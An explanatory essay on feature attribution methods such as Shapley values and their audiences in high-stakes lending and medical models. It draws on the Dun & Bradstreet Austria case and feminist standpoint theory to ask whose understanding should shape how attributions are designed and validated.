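# Whose understanding counts as an explanation: standpoint theory and the audience for feature attribution in high-stakes models

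## What is a feature attribution, and who reads it?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a predictive model's output. A feature is one of the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income, and an attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. The methods belong to explainable AI, a research field that exists because many accurate models are too complicated for anyone to read directly. Banks, insurers and companies that moderate online content use attributions. Developers usually choose the method and check its results, but the model's errors affect the people whose loans or jobs depend on it.

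An Austrian case suggests what those people may want to know. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the data protection authority, and the dispute eventually reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), records that the firm had told her certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". The firm had also sent her a score that rated her credit standing as very good.

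A developer looking at this refusal would want to know whether the model had made a mistake and which input caused it. The operator needs to know whether it can rely on the assessment and what to tell a customer who complains. A regulator needs to know whether the firm handled the data lawfully. CK needs to know which facts about her counted against her, whether they were correct, and how to contest the result.

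Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that even her question contains two: why the system denied her credit, and why she is not creditworthy (if she isn't). Models often rely on proxies, features that carry information about something else. If a model marks an applicant down for her postcode, the postcode explains the refusal, but she learns nothing from it about whether she pays her bills.

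In a case about a woman's automated credit assessment, an expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm that scored her to hand over her data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she has a right to an explanation she can understand well enough to challenge the decision, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step provides one. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. A feature attribution is also much shorter than a formula, but it divides responsibility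 for the result among the inputs rather than showing how different inputs would have changed it.

### The Shapley value

Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, define feature attribution broadly as any quantitative assignment of importance or influence to a model's inputs. The best-known way to produce one is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. SHAP is a widely used family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values for model outputs.

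The procedure starts with all of the applicant's features hidden, then reveals them one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The size of the change depends on which features were already revealed, so the procedure goes through every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

In symbols, let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are revealed. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

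$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

A lender's model might use two inputs, income and postcode, to estimate an applicant's risk of default. For one applicant, the estimate is 0.20 with neither input revealed, 0.30 with only income, 0.40 with only postcode, and 0.70 with both.

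| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Postcode first | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The attributions are 0.20 for income and 0.30 for postcode. They sum to 0.50, the difference between 0.20 and 0.70. Shapley values always add up in this way.

Income adds 0.10 when revealed alone and postcode adds 0.20, for a total of 0.30. The other 0.20 of the gap appears only when the model has both, presumably because it treats this income in this postcode as worse than either fact alone would suggest. The formula splits that joint effect equally between the two features, so nobody who sees only the final numbers can tell that two-fifths of the gap came from the combination.

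The starting figure of 0.20 comes from the baseline, the reference case or population against which the method explains an output. In this example, the baseline is all applicants. If we instead compare the same woman only with applicants from her own postcode, and assume that their incomes are spread like everyone else's, the starting prediction becomes 0.40 because they all share that postcode. Revealing her postcode then changes nothing, and revealing her income moves the prediction to 0.70, so postcode gets an attribution of zero and income gets 0.30.

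Neither set of numbers contains an error. The model and the formula are the same, and so is the applicant. But an applicant who suspects that the lender penalises her neighbourhood needs the first comparison, and whoever sets the baseline decides whether she gets it. (Researchers also dispute how to fill in the hidden features when features are correlated, as income and postcode usually are, and whether the axioms behind the Shapley value suit explanation at all.)

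This also helps explain why CK learned so little from the firm's statement about "equal weighting". If a score is a weighted sum, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the baseline value. Two inputs can therefore have equal weights while one contributes nothing, because the person's value matches the baseline, and the other accounts for the whole refusal. The firm's statement could have been true and still left out the information CK needed to object.

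Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require a prediction for every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Twenty features give about a million subsets. Sixty features, a number one data scientist mentioned in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), give more than a billion billion. Software therefore approximates the values, often by sampling, and Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same applicant with different random seeds can identify different features as the important ones.

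### One case or many

The numbers in the table form a local attribution, which explains one output. A global attribution describes the model's behaviour over many cases. A common way to produce one is to calculate local attributions for a large sample, drop the plus and minus signs, and average the results for each feature. If the signs were kept, a postcode effect of +0.30 for one applicant and −0.30 for another would average to zero.

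Some global measures are calculated without attributions for individual cases. Hancox-Li and Kumar trace one influential version to the statistician Leo Breiman, who counted a variable as important if deleting it seriously reduced the model's accuracy. This differs from the quantity in the example, because a feature can change one person's score a lot while adding very little to the model's overall accuracy.

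Averaging attributions makes sense for tabular data such as a loan book, where "income" means the same thing in every row. It works much less well for images. One organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed was trying to detect smiles in videos of drivers, and its engineers could learn something from the heat maps for a single video. They could not summarise the maps across 100 million frames, because the same pixel might show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next, which makes its average attribution meaningless.

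CK needs a local attribution. A risk team that wants to know whether a model relies on postcodes in general will ask for a global one, and may accept an average that hides what happens to a few people.

### The audiences

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort the readers of explanations into four groups. Developers want to debug and improve the model. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, use its outputs to make decisions. Validators, who are auditors, compliance officers and sometimes advocacy groups, check for fairness and legal compliance. Subjects are the patients and customers affected by the decisions, and they want to understand or contest them. A clearer name for a member of this last group is "decision subject", meaning a person about whom a model's output helps to make a decision. One person can hold several of these roles.

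The same framework then assigns SHAP and the other main attribution methods to developers and validators, and recommends counterfactuals for decision subjects. This is a design proposal, not an experimental result, but an example from Martens and colleagues shows its appeal. They imagine a rejected applicant who receives a SHAP list of the top 100 features, when another 200 dollars of income would have been enough to get the loan. A counterfactual would tell her what change would have got her the loan. It would not tell her how much her postcode counted against her, which she would need to know if her complaint is that postcodes should not count.

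### Who reads attributions in practice

The classic study of who reads feature attributions is now dated. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations, and around thirty of those people described how their organisations had deployed explanations. Feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The main readers were machine learning engineers, who used attributions to check models before release, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The sample was not representative of industry, because most of the organisations in the deployment interviews belonged to one non-profit, the Partnership on AI.

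One firm in the study helped financial institutions explain credit models. Risk analysts there reviewed Shapley values before launch to make sure the model used the features a human would use. The firm also had a format that customer support staff could pass on, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". It hoped to show such explanations to end users eventually, but had not yet done so.

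That format can mislead because it shows the size of each attribution as a percentage of the total without showing that the percentages depend on a baseline. The applicant in the worked example would hear that her postcode decided 60% of the outcome and her income 40%. If the baseline were her own neighbourhood, she would hear that her income decided 100%.

Interviewees said organisations kept attributions internal because of slow computation and privacy risks for some kinds of explanation. They also worried that attributions could reveal spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data with no causal basis. Organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the implicit truth about what an explanation should look like. When an attribution differed from an expert's intuition, engineers had something to investigate. The quality criterion for the loan officers' attributions was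 completeness, which an attribution can meet without being useful to its reader. Completeness means that the numbers add up to the gap, as 0.20 and 0.30 do above.

Use has since spread, at least in British finance, where models for tabular data dominate. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI employed some explainability method. Feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%) were the most common. Gradient boosting, a technique that combines many small decision trees and works mostly on tables, accounted for 32% of all use cases, against 10% for transformers, the design behind language models. AI adoption rose to 86% of firms in the next survey (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). But the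 2024 percentages measure which methods firms use, not who reads the results, so a bank that computes Shapley values for its own validation team is counted the same way as one that sends an explanation to every rejected applicant.

The most recent evidence on who reads feature attributions is a small survey in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which asked 34 people who had used explanation methods about a recent project. Twenty-four had used feature attribution. Respondents could name more than one intended audience: 21 named machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 named domain experts and 10 named non-experts. The last figure may well overstate how often explanations reach non-experts, because about 70% of the respondents were academics and the question was about intended readers, not actual ones. Only four respondents had run a user study to check their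 explanations, while 15 had compared them with expert knowledge. Eight had either assumed or not evaluated faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model does.

With language models the features are usually words, and an attribution highlights the ones that pushed the output one way or the other. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight used SHAP-based methods and seven used LIME, which also changes the input and measures how the output changes. Their projects included matching CVs to jobs and deciding insurance claims. Eleven of the 15 found their methods insufficient for their goals. Some said an explanation that made sense to them was unclear to clients, and that the usual methods become infeasible on large language models.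 Much of the computing difficulty comes from the arithmetic above, because every altered text needs another run of the model and a CV has hundreds of words.

The order of readers that Bhatt and colleagues found, with engineers first and domain experts second, seems to hold in later studies, although their samples are small. All of these studies questioned people and firms on the supply side, so they cannot show how many applicants or patients have ever received an attribution, or how they interpreted it.

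The usual justification for this arrangement is that decision subjects lack the knowledge to judge an explanation. Dhar and colleagues rate them "low" on both technical and domain knowledge. The technical rating is fair for most people, but the domain rating is more doubtful, because a woman whom lenders keep refusing may know things about her neighbourhood, or about the errors in her file, that no loan officer knows. Hancox-Li and Kumar ask "Desirable to whom?" when developers call a property of an attribution method desirable.

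Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy, holds that marginalised people can be better placed than others to know how social arrangements work against them. Should that claim shape how developers design and validate feature attributions in areas such as credit, hiring, welfare and health?

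## What does standpoint theory say marginalised people are better placed to know?

Standpoint theory started as a claim about class. Hegel had argued that the relation between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side, and Marx, Engels and later the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács applied the idea to capitalism. They thought workers have a better starting point for understanding the system than its owners do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* dates the feminist version to the 1970s, when scholars in several disciplines asked whether something similar holds for women.

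The sociologist Dorothy Smith wanted research to begin from women's place in everyday life. In a 1983 essay, the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock applied Marx's analysis of labour to the work that men usually left to women, such as raising children and caring for the sick. In one of her examples, the heroine of a novel cleans a toilet that three men use and decides that the job keeps women in touch with necessity. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins extended the theory to race. Black women who worked as servants in white households saw those families up close every day but never belonged to them, a position Collins called the "outsider within" in 1986.

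Sandra Harding, a philosopher of science, turned this into advice for researchers. She argued that research which starts from marginalised lives gives a less distorted account of everyone's lives, including those of the powerful. Scientists usually have colleagues check their work to stop one researcher's bias from affecting the result, but this fails when the colleagues share the bias. Harding's standard, which she called "strong objectivity", also requires researchers to examine the assumptions of their whole community. People outside the community are more likely to notice those assumptions.

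### Three theses

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, divides standpoint theory into three theses. One of them, the situated knowledge thesis, holds that people's social location, meaning their position in social structures, shapes what they experience and therefore what they come to know. In a well-known example, two people approach the same building, and one sees the entrance while the other, who uses a wheelchair, sees a flight of stairs and no ramp.

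According to the achievement thesis, a standpoint is a critical understanding of a social location that people reach through collective reflection or struggle. Nobody has one simply by being poor or being a woman. The epistemic privilege thesis is that the powerless can know some things better than the powerful do, and it is the controversial one because it ranks people.

Toole thinks philosophers have failed to separate two claims under this last heading, one about locations and one about standpoints. She calls the benefit of a location an epistemic advantage. A person has this advantage on a question if she is more likely than someone else to answer it correctly, either because she has more relevant evidence or because she reasons better with the evidence she has. The definition comes from philosophers' work on disagreement, where the usual example is two friends who split a restaurant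 bill in their heads and get different totals. Neither has much reason to trust her own answer over her friend's if both are sober and have read the bill, but if one has drunk too much or guessed without looking at it, the other has an advantage.

Most people would accept that mechanics and cancer doctors have advantages of this kind. Toole claims that marginalised people also tend to have an advantage in knowing how their own marginalisation works.

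Epistemic privilege is the superior knowledge that Toole claims for an achieved standpoint. People achieve a standpoint through consciousness-raising, in which they meet, compare experiences, look for what those experiences have in common and work out why. Toole compares this to medical training. If a doctor and a patient read the same file, which lists anxiety, a flushed face and a fast heartbeat, only the doctor will infer high blood pressure. Similarly, someone who has learned the concept of colourism (prejudice against darker skin) will notice that light-skinned Black actresses get more roles and magazine covers than dark-skinned ones, which someone without the concept could miss even after years of looking at the same covers.

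Suppose a lender has refused several people on one housing estate. Each knows her own income, payment record and date of refusal. If they meet and compare their letters, they may find that the lender gave the same answer to people with different finances. None of them knew this before, and they had to work together to find it out.

This is why Toole concludes that marginalisation is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic privilege. Someone can live on the estate for decades and never compare letters, while an outsider who joins the group, listens and learns to use its concepts can come to know what the group knows. She does think marginalisation is necessary for at least some epistemic advantages, because only people who live in a particular position have certain experiences, but it doesn't guarantee those advantages.

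Theorists disagree about whether only marginalised people can have this epistemic privilege. Sharon Crasnow writes that marginalisation is necessary for it, and Collins describes Black women's angle of vision as unavailable to others, while Harding denies that any such restriction exists. Tilton (2024) works out what the restrictive view implies in *That's Above My Paygrade*. If only marginalised people can reach a standpoint, and people without one can't know certain important things, then a white developer can never learn those things about racism, however hard she tries, and she has a respectable-sounding excuse for not trying.

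Toole's version is more useful to model developers because it describes something they could learn. But her comparison with medicine is incomplete. We trust doctors' training partly because hospitals can count how many patients recover or die. Toole treats consciousness-raising as both necessary and sufficient for epistemic privilege, but she offers no comparable check and leaves open how to tell who has achieved a standpoint. A group can compare experiences and agree on a false explanation. For example, the people on the estate might blame their postcode when the real cause was a faulty batch of credit records.

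### Evidence, motive and attention

According to one explanation, marginalised people are better informed because they come across more of the evidence. Tilton suggests, for example, that a woman who works in a philosophy department can probably say more accurately than a man whether it is sexist.

Marginalised people also have to learn how the powerful think, but the powerful don't have to understand them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Māori in New Zealand, who had to learn English to survive colonisation, while the colonists could get by without learning Māori. Similarly, a benefit claimant has to work out which documents the office wants and which phrases will get her claim rejected, whereas the official can process it without knowing anything about life on benefits.

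Motive may also give marginalised people an advantage, because someone harmed by an error has a stronger reason to look for it. One wrongly refused applicant makes almost no difference to a model's accuracy, so the developer may never look into her case, but she may lose a flat over it. However, a reason to look for errors doesn't necessarily motivate people to be right, since a person whom a lender has turned down also has a reason to believe that the lender was unfair. Toole accepts that marginalised people can have motivational disadvantages too.

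Experiencing oppression may also train people's attention. The philosopher Quill Kukla uses the term "second nature" for a habit of noticing certain things, which people acquire through training or long experience. A radiologist notices the shadow on a scan, and a woman who has sat through many meetings notices who gets interrupted. Toole thinks that people who experience a pattern of oppression become quicker to spot further instances of it. This seems right, but they may also see the pattern where it isn't there. How often they are mistaken is an empirical question.

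### When testimony travels one way

Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, proposes a mechanism that doesn't depend on anyone's experiences, motives or habits. She starts from the familiar complaint that members of dominant groups ignore what marginalised people tell them, while marginalised people have to listen to everyone. Her evidence includes Meera Deo's study of legal academics, in which one participant counted more than ten times when her colleagues ignored an idea of hers and then welcomed it from a man.

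Wu built a computer simulation to find out how this one-way listening affects each side's beliefs. The simulated people, or agents, all choose between the same two options, A and B. They know that A succeeds half the time, but they don't know whether B is better or worse. B is in fact better. Each agent starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, the agents who think B is probably better try it, and the rest stay with A. They then share their results and revise their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

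Say that B succeeds 60% of the time if it is the better option and 40% of the time if it is the worse one. An agent who is 70% confident in B tries it once, and it succeeds. Her new confidence is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.78$$

A failure would have lowered her confidence that B is better to about 0.61. Trying A would have left it at 0.70, because A succeeds half the time whether or not B is better. So an agent who stops believing in B after a few unlucky tries also stops producing evidence about it. If everyone she listens to has also given up on B, she will never discover the mistake.

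Wu then divides the agents into two groups that differ only in whose results they learn from. Marginalised agents learn from everybody's results, while dominant agents learn only from one another's. She varies the size of the community from 3 to 18 agents, the marginalised group's share of it from a sixth to two-thirds, the number of tries per round and the success rate of B, and runs each combination 10,000 times.

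The marginalised group found the truth more often than the dominant group, and sooner, partly because its members see more data. But they also did better than agents in a community where everyone listens to everyone, who see just as much data. In that community, a run of bad luck with B reaches all the agents at once, and they may all abandon it. In the divided community, dominant agents hear less of the bad news, so some of them keep testing B for longer, and their results give the marginalised agents a chance to correct themselves. This effect is not reliable when the problem is so easy that the agents solve it within about three rounds. The divided community as a whole does worse than one where everyone listens. Sometimes it splits permanently, with the marginalised group right about B and the dominant group still wrong because it does not hear the marginalised group's evidence.

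Wu also tested a version in which agents connect mainly with their own group, and another in which dominant agents give less weight to the other group's results but don't ignore them.

| Version | Marginalised group compared with the dominant group |
|---|---|
| Dominant agents ignore the other group | Right more often, and sooner |
| The same, but agents connect mainly within their own group | Right more often, even with fewer connections; slower unless it has clearly more connections |
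| Dominant agents only discount the other group | Right equally often, but sooner |

The marginalised group is therefore more accurate only if dominant agents ignore it completely. If they give its results even a little weight, both groups end up with the same belief, though the marginalised group reaches it sooner.

A more serious condition is that marginalised agents must be able to see the dominant group's results. Kevin Zollman, whose earlier model Wu adapted, stresses this in his commentary on Wu in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. If a society shuts a group out of education, that group may never see the dominant group's evidence, and then the mechanism doesn't apply.

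Credit scoring looks a lot like a case where the condition fails. Lenders collect data on every applicant and share very little of it, as CK found in Austria. Wu notes that if the dominant group withholds its own evidence while still using everyone else's, the dominant group gets the advantage instead. The lender should then know more than its applicants about anything that shows up in repayment records. An important exception is that a lender doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it resembles an agent who has given up on B. Some of those people know they could repay a loan because they borrowed elsewhere and did.

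### Why the knowledge may not reach developers

Even if an affected group (people who share a social position and face the same kind of error from a model) knows something useful, developers may not learn of it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways this happens. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves people unable to make sense of an important experience or explain it to others.

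*Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello, 2025) discusses Fricker's best-known example of the second problem, the case of Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University. An academic there repeatedly harassed and groped her, and she eventually left the job. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to state why she had left. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, so she gave personal reasons, and the state turned down her claim. A group of women who met to compare such experiences later chose the term.

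Wood's story closely fits Toole's account of consciousness-raising. It also shows that a group can develop a concept for its own experience and still not be understood outside the group, because officials have to learn the concept too. Both kinds of injustice could block a complaint about a model. Support staff might dismiss a caller as angry about being denied a loan, which would be testimonial injustice if they did so out of prejudice. Or they might believe the caller but have no category for the complaint.

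Feature attribution makes the second problem worse, because it assigns numbers only to the inputs that developers chose to include. Suppose a woman missed payments only because the benefits office paid her late. The model has an input for missed payments but none for who was at fault. An attribution will correctly show that missed payments lowered her score, but no ranking of the existing inputs will show that the benefits office caused them. A loan officer who reviews the attribution will probably find it reasonable. The firms that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed relied on this kind of expert judgement to decide whether an explanation looked right.

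### Could an outsider learn the same things?

The philosopher Lidal Dror, whose critique of the privilege thesis is the most discussed, accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their own oppression. But Dror thinks this is a contingent fact about who usually has the evidence and the motivation, both of which anyone could in principle have. *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* (Walter and Mossner, 2026) sets out this argument in detail and rejects it. Dror imagines Jane, a white activist who knows practically everything anyone could learn from books and data about the oppression of Black Americans. Jane doesn't know what it feels like to be Black, and the question is what else she is missing.

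According to Dror, marginalised people have little advantage in knowing what is oppressive. A practice is oppressive mostly because of how it treats people, for example by giving them less freedom than others, and an observer can establish that without having experienced it. Most claims about oppression don't depend on how people feel, though some do. Dror suggests that historians and social scientists are the best placed to know, since they can study the question systematically.

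If that's correct, social location is only a rough guide to who knows what. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) concludes that someone who knows nothing about two people except that one belongs to an oppressed group should ask that person about oppression. But location matters only because it tends to go with relevant experience, better incentives and contact with others in the same position, so an investigator who can find out about these directly should use them instead. For example, a member of a racial minority whose family wealth has shielded her from discrimination may have little to report about it.

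Walter and Mossner reply that Dror treats feelings as an addition to knowledge people already have. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Goldie, in which a man knows from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous. Then he slips and hears the ice crack. He now understands the danger differently, in a way that moves him to act, although he has learned no new fact about the lake.

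They think the same applies to oppression, and their main example is sexual harassment. The same remark can be harassment or flirtation, depending partly on how its target experiences it, so no list of forbidden behaviours will be complete. An outsider who has learned from testimony that groping and catcalling count will still have to guess about a look that lasts too long. Women who have experienced harassment can often tell, sometimes through what the philosopher Alison Jaggar called "outlaw emotions", such as unease at a compliment they believe should please them.

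Walter and Mossner say that Jane can ask Black people what they know, and that her need to ask proves their point. She could in principle work out mathematics alone if mathematicians stopped talking to her, but she would have no other way to learn what Black people know if they did the same.

This is a good argument about concepts that depend on how people experience them, and some of those matter in high-stakes decisions. It applies to whether a welfare interview is degrading, but not to whether a credit score drops when someone changes the postcode, which Jane could test in an afternoon with access to the model. Walter and Mossner also admit that the dispute makes little practical difference, since on either view people who haven't experienced a form of oppression need to listen to people who have.

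Vanello argues more modestly that people who have suffered a wrong gain an understanding of what it means to live as someone to whom it happened, and claims no general privilege for them. A historian may know far more than a survivor about how the Holocaust came about, but we would not accept the historian's lecture as a substitute for the survivor's testimony. If Vanello is right, it is a mistake to treat decision subjects only as a source of bug reports. They may also be able to explain why an error that looks small in the data is serious, but this requires asking them different questions.

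### Essentialism and false consciousness

In 1997 Susan Hekman accused Hartsock of essentialism, or treating women as if they all shared one nature or one set of experiences. Hartsock vehemently denied it, but the toilet example shows why the worry arises. A rich woman who pays someone else to clean her bathroom learns nothing about necessity from it. Walter and Mossner also point out that a Black woman's experience is not a white woman's experience of sexism plus a Black man's experience of racism. Uma Narayan observed that oppression often consists partly in keeping people away from education. Even if oppression brings some knowledge, this makes it hard to believe that the most oppressed people in the world have the best knowledge.

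Defenders reply that the theory never required the members of a group to share a nature. There are many standpoints, and people reach one by working on a problem they have in common. In Wu's simulation, the groups differ only in who listens to whom, and the marginalised agents lose their advantage if the others cut them off entirely, so the most excluded people don't automatically know more. These replies work best when the group is narrow. In a dispute about credit scores, "tenants whose records the credit bureau keeps mixing up" is a much more promising group than "women", which is far too broad, because the tenants all face the same error, although it is still unclear who could speak for them.

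False consciousness is a harder problem. The term comes from Marxism and describes people who accept the ideas that keep them down. For example, a woman whom lenders have refused five times may conclude that she is bad with money. *Oppression, False Consciousness, and Emancipation* (Dror, 2021) argues that oppressive systems last partly because they distort how the oppressed see their own situation. Understanding oppression therefore requires theory that goes beyond what oppressed people currently believe.

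Standpoint theorists can answer that this is why they say a standpoint must be achieved. The woman with five refusals has a location but not yet a standpoint, and talking to her neighbours might change her mind. But if theorists say that everyone who agrees with them has a standpoint and attribute every disagreement to false consciousness, no evidence could count against them. They need a check that doesn't depend on who agrees with whom. Such a check is hard to find for many social questions, but it's often easier with a predictive model, because someone with access can change an input and see whether the output changes.

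### How far the claim reaches

Among early standpoint theorists, Hartsock thought that women's position could support more accurate beliefs about human activity in general, and some others extended the claim to the natural world. The mechanisms above don't justify claims this broad. They give people extra evidence, motive and alertness about what happens to them, which is why Toole and Dror both limit the advantage to knowledge of how marginalisation works.

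A decision subject who has been refused loans for years might learn that forty households in a converted warehouse share one address, or that the credit bureau confuses her with a cousin of the same name. These facts could explain an error that puzzles the developers, and she may be the only person in the process who knows them. Her experience gives her no special knowledge of the model's internals, such as which baseline the lender's software used or whether an attribution is faithful to the model.

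She can also identify a pattern correctly but mistake its cause. Suppose she is right that the lender penalises her neighbourhood. She will naturally suspect the postcode, but her length of tenancy, her type of bank account or the shop where she tops up her phone could carry much the same information. Finding out which of them the model uses requires access to it.

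## Must an explanation make sense to the person it concerns?

A woman who suspects that a lender penalises her postcode needs someone with access to the model to tell her what it did. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether she has to understand the answer for it to count as an explanation, and much of the confusion comes from treating three separate claims as one. Her question depends on what she wants to know, and her ability to follow the answer depends on what she already knows. Whether the answer is true depends on neither, because it concerns what the model did before she asked.

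The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of starlight bending as it passes the sun. A trained physicist may find an explanation from Einstein's field equations illuminating and most other people will find it unintelligible, but the reason the light bends doesn't depend on who hears the explanation.

### One refusal, three questions

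The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) gives the best-known account of how explanations depend on the people who ask for them. On this account, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and we don't know which question someone has asked until we know three things: the fact she wants explained (the topic), that fact together with the alternatives she has in mind (the contrast class), and the kind of reason she is looking for (the relevance relation).

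An engineer can use the same words, "Why is this electrical conductor warped?", to ask different questions. She may want to know why this conductor warped when the one beside it didn't, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. She may want to know what events led up to the damage or, if she already knows those, what standing conditions made it possible, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength.

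Van Fraassen also sets conditions on the answer. It must be true, it must make the topic more probable compared with the alternatives, and it must do better than the other answers on offer. One way to lose that last comparison is for another answer to "screen off" the first. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of all applicants but 60% of those from one postcode. Living there makes a refusal more probable. But suppose also that people with the same length of tenancy get refused equally often wherever they live:

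$$\Pr(\text{refusal} \mid \text{tenancy, postcode}) = \Pr(\text{refusal} \mid \text{tenancy})$$

The postcode then adds no information once we know the tenancy, so the tenancy is the better answer.

The applicant from the worked example, whose estimated risk of default was 0.70, could ask about her refusal in at least three ways.

| Her question | What she compares it with | The reason she wants | An answer |
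|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me, when you accept most people? | Applicants in general | What raised her estimated risk | Her postcode added 0.30 and her income 0.20 |
| Why did you refuse me, when you accept most of my neighbours? | Applicants from her postcode | What raised her estimated risk | Her income added 0.30 |
| Why should my postcode count against me? | A decision that ignores postcodes | What would justify the practice | Evidence that postcodes predict default, and an argument that it is fair to use them |

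The baseline of a Shapley value works as a contrast class, so the two sets of numbers can differ without either being wrong, because they are answers to different questions. No baseline will produce an answer to the question about justification, so a lender that replies to that question with an attribution has not answered it.

Questions can also rest on a mistake. If I ask whether you wore the black hat or the white one yesterday, you may have to say "neither", which van Fraassen calls a correction. A loan applicant who asks "Why does the model penalise my postcode?" assumes that it does. If the model uses her length of tenancy instead, the lender should correct the question, however sure she is that her postcode counted against her.

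This is compatible with the idea that an explanation is either correct or not. Van Fraassen went further and argued that context also settles what explains what. In a short story in the book, a guest complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace. The host explains that he built the tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year, and the length of the shadow follows from the height. That night a maid tells the guest that the host had killed a woman he loved, and that he made the tower high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he first declared his love. In the maid's version, the shadow seems to explain the height.

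Kitcher and Salmon (1987) rejected this in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. In the maid's version, the host's wish for a long shadow explains the tower's height, and that wish came before the tower. The direction of cause and effect stays the same whoever is asking. They also complained that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation, so someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and then explain the time of a person's death by the position of the planets.

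His defenders can reply that astral influence isn't a relevant kind of reason in a scientific conversation, because modern science doesn't accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds this reply plausible but says it gives no guidance when scientists agree about the facts and still dispute whether a theory explains them. Disputes about feature attribution often take this form. Two engineers can agree on every number a model produces and disagree about whether its Shapley values explain anything.

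Kitcher and Salmon seem to be right, at least for predictive models. The asker chooses the question, which even traditional theories of explanation can allow. Once she has specified the contrast and the kind of reason she wants, her interests no longer affect which answer is right.

### Explanatory pragmatism

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, apply this family of ideas to AI. They define an explanation as an act of communication that aims at understanding, and measure understanding by what people can infer. For example, a person could memorise that hard disks store programs and that overheating damages components, and still have no idea why her own computer has stopped working. Someone can also understand a fridge well enough to keep food fresh but need another person to repair it when it breaks.

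A system is explainable to an audience, for a given purpose, to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences the purpose requires. If a developer claims that a model is explainable, Nyrup and Robinson would ask to whom and for what purpose, which inferences those people need to make, what information would let them do so, and who should supply it.

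Nyrup and Robinson's main case is a model from a military hospital in Beijing that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. It was 88% accurate on patients whose data was not used to build it. Its developers called it interpretable because it is a simple weighted sum of nine inputs, most of them measures of activity in brain regions that neuroscientists already study. Nyrup and Robinson agree that this makes it highly explainable to researchers, who can compare it with earlier findings.

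A patient's relatives need to make different inferences. Eight patients in the test data regained consciousness although doctors had scored them below the legal threshold at which a family may withdraw life support. The model correctly predicted recovery for seven of them. A family deciding about life support would want to know about the eighth, but they can't learn this from a ranking of brain regions.

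Sometimes the audience doesn't want reasons for individual outputs. Clinicians who used a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had little interest in what caused a given case, since the cause didn't change the treatment. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how its makers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support.

Nyrup and Robinson list five obstacles to this kind of understanding. Three are the familiar ones of secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity. The other two concern the connection between a model and the rest of what people know. In a toy example, a model predicts traffic jams at a junction from the activity in one group of camera pixels. One obstacle arises if the pixels are scattered across several cameras, because nobody can say what they represent. The other arises if the pixels show a car park on the other side of the city.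 Everyone can see what they represent, but people lack the knowledge of local traffic that would explain why the car park matters.

This last obstacle can affect the developer more than the decision subject. If an attribution ranks "four addresses in two years" first, an engineer can easily understand the phrase and may read it as a sign of an unreliable borrower. A tenant on an estate where landlords offer only six-month leases would read it differently, and could explain it to the engineer.

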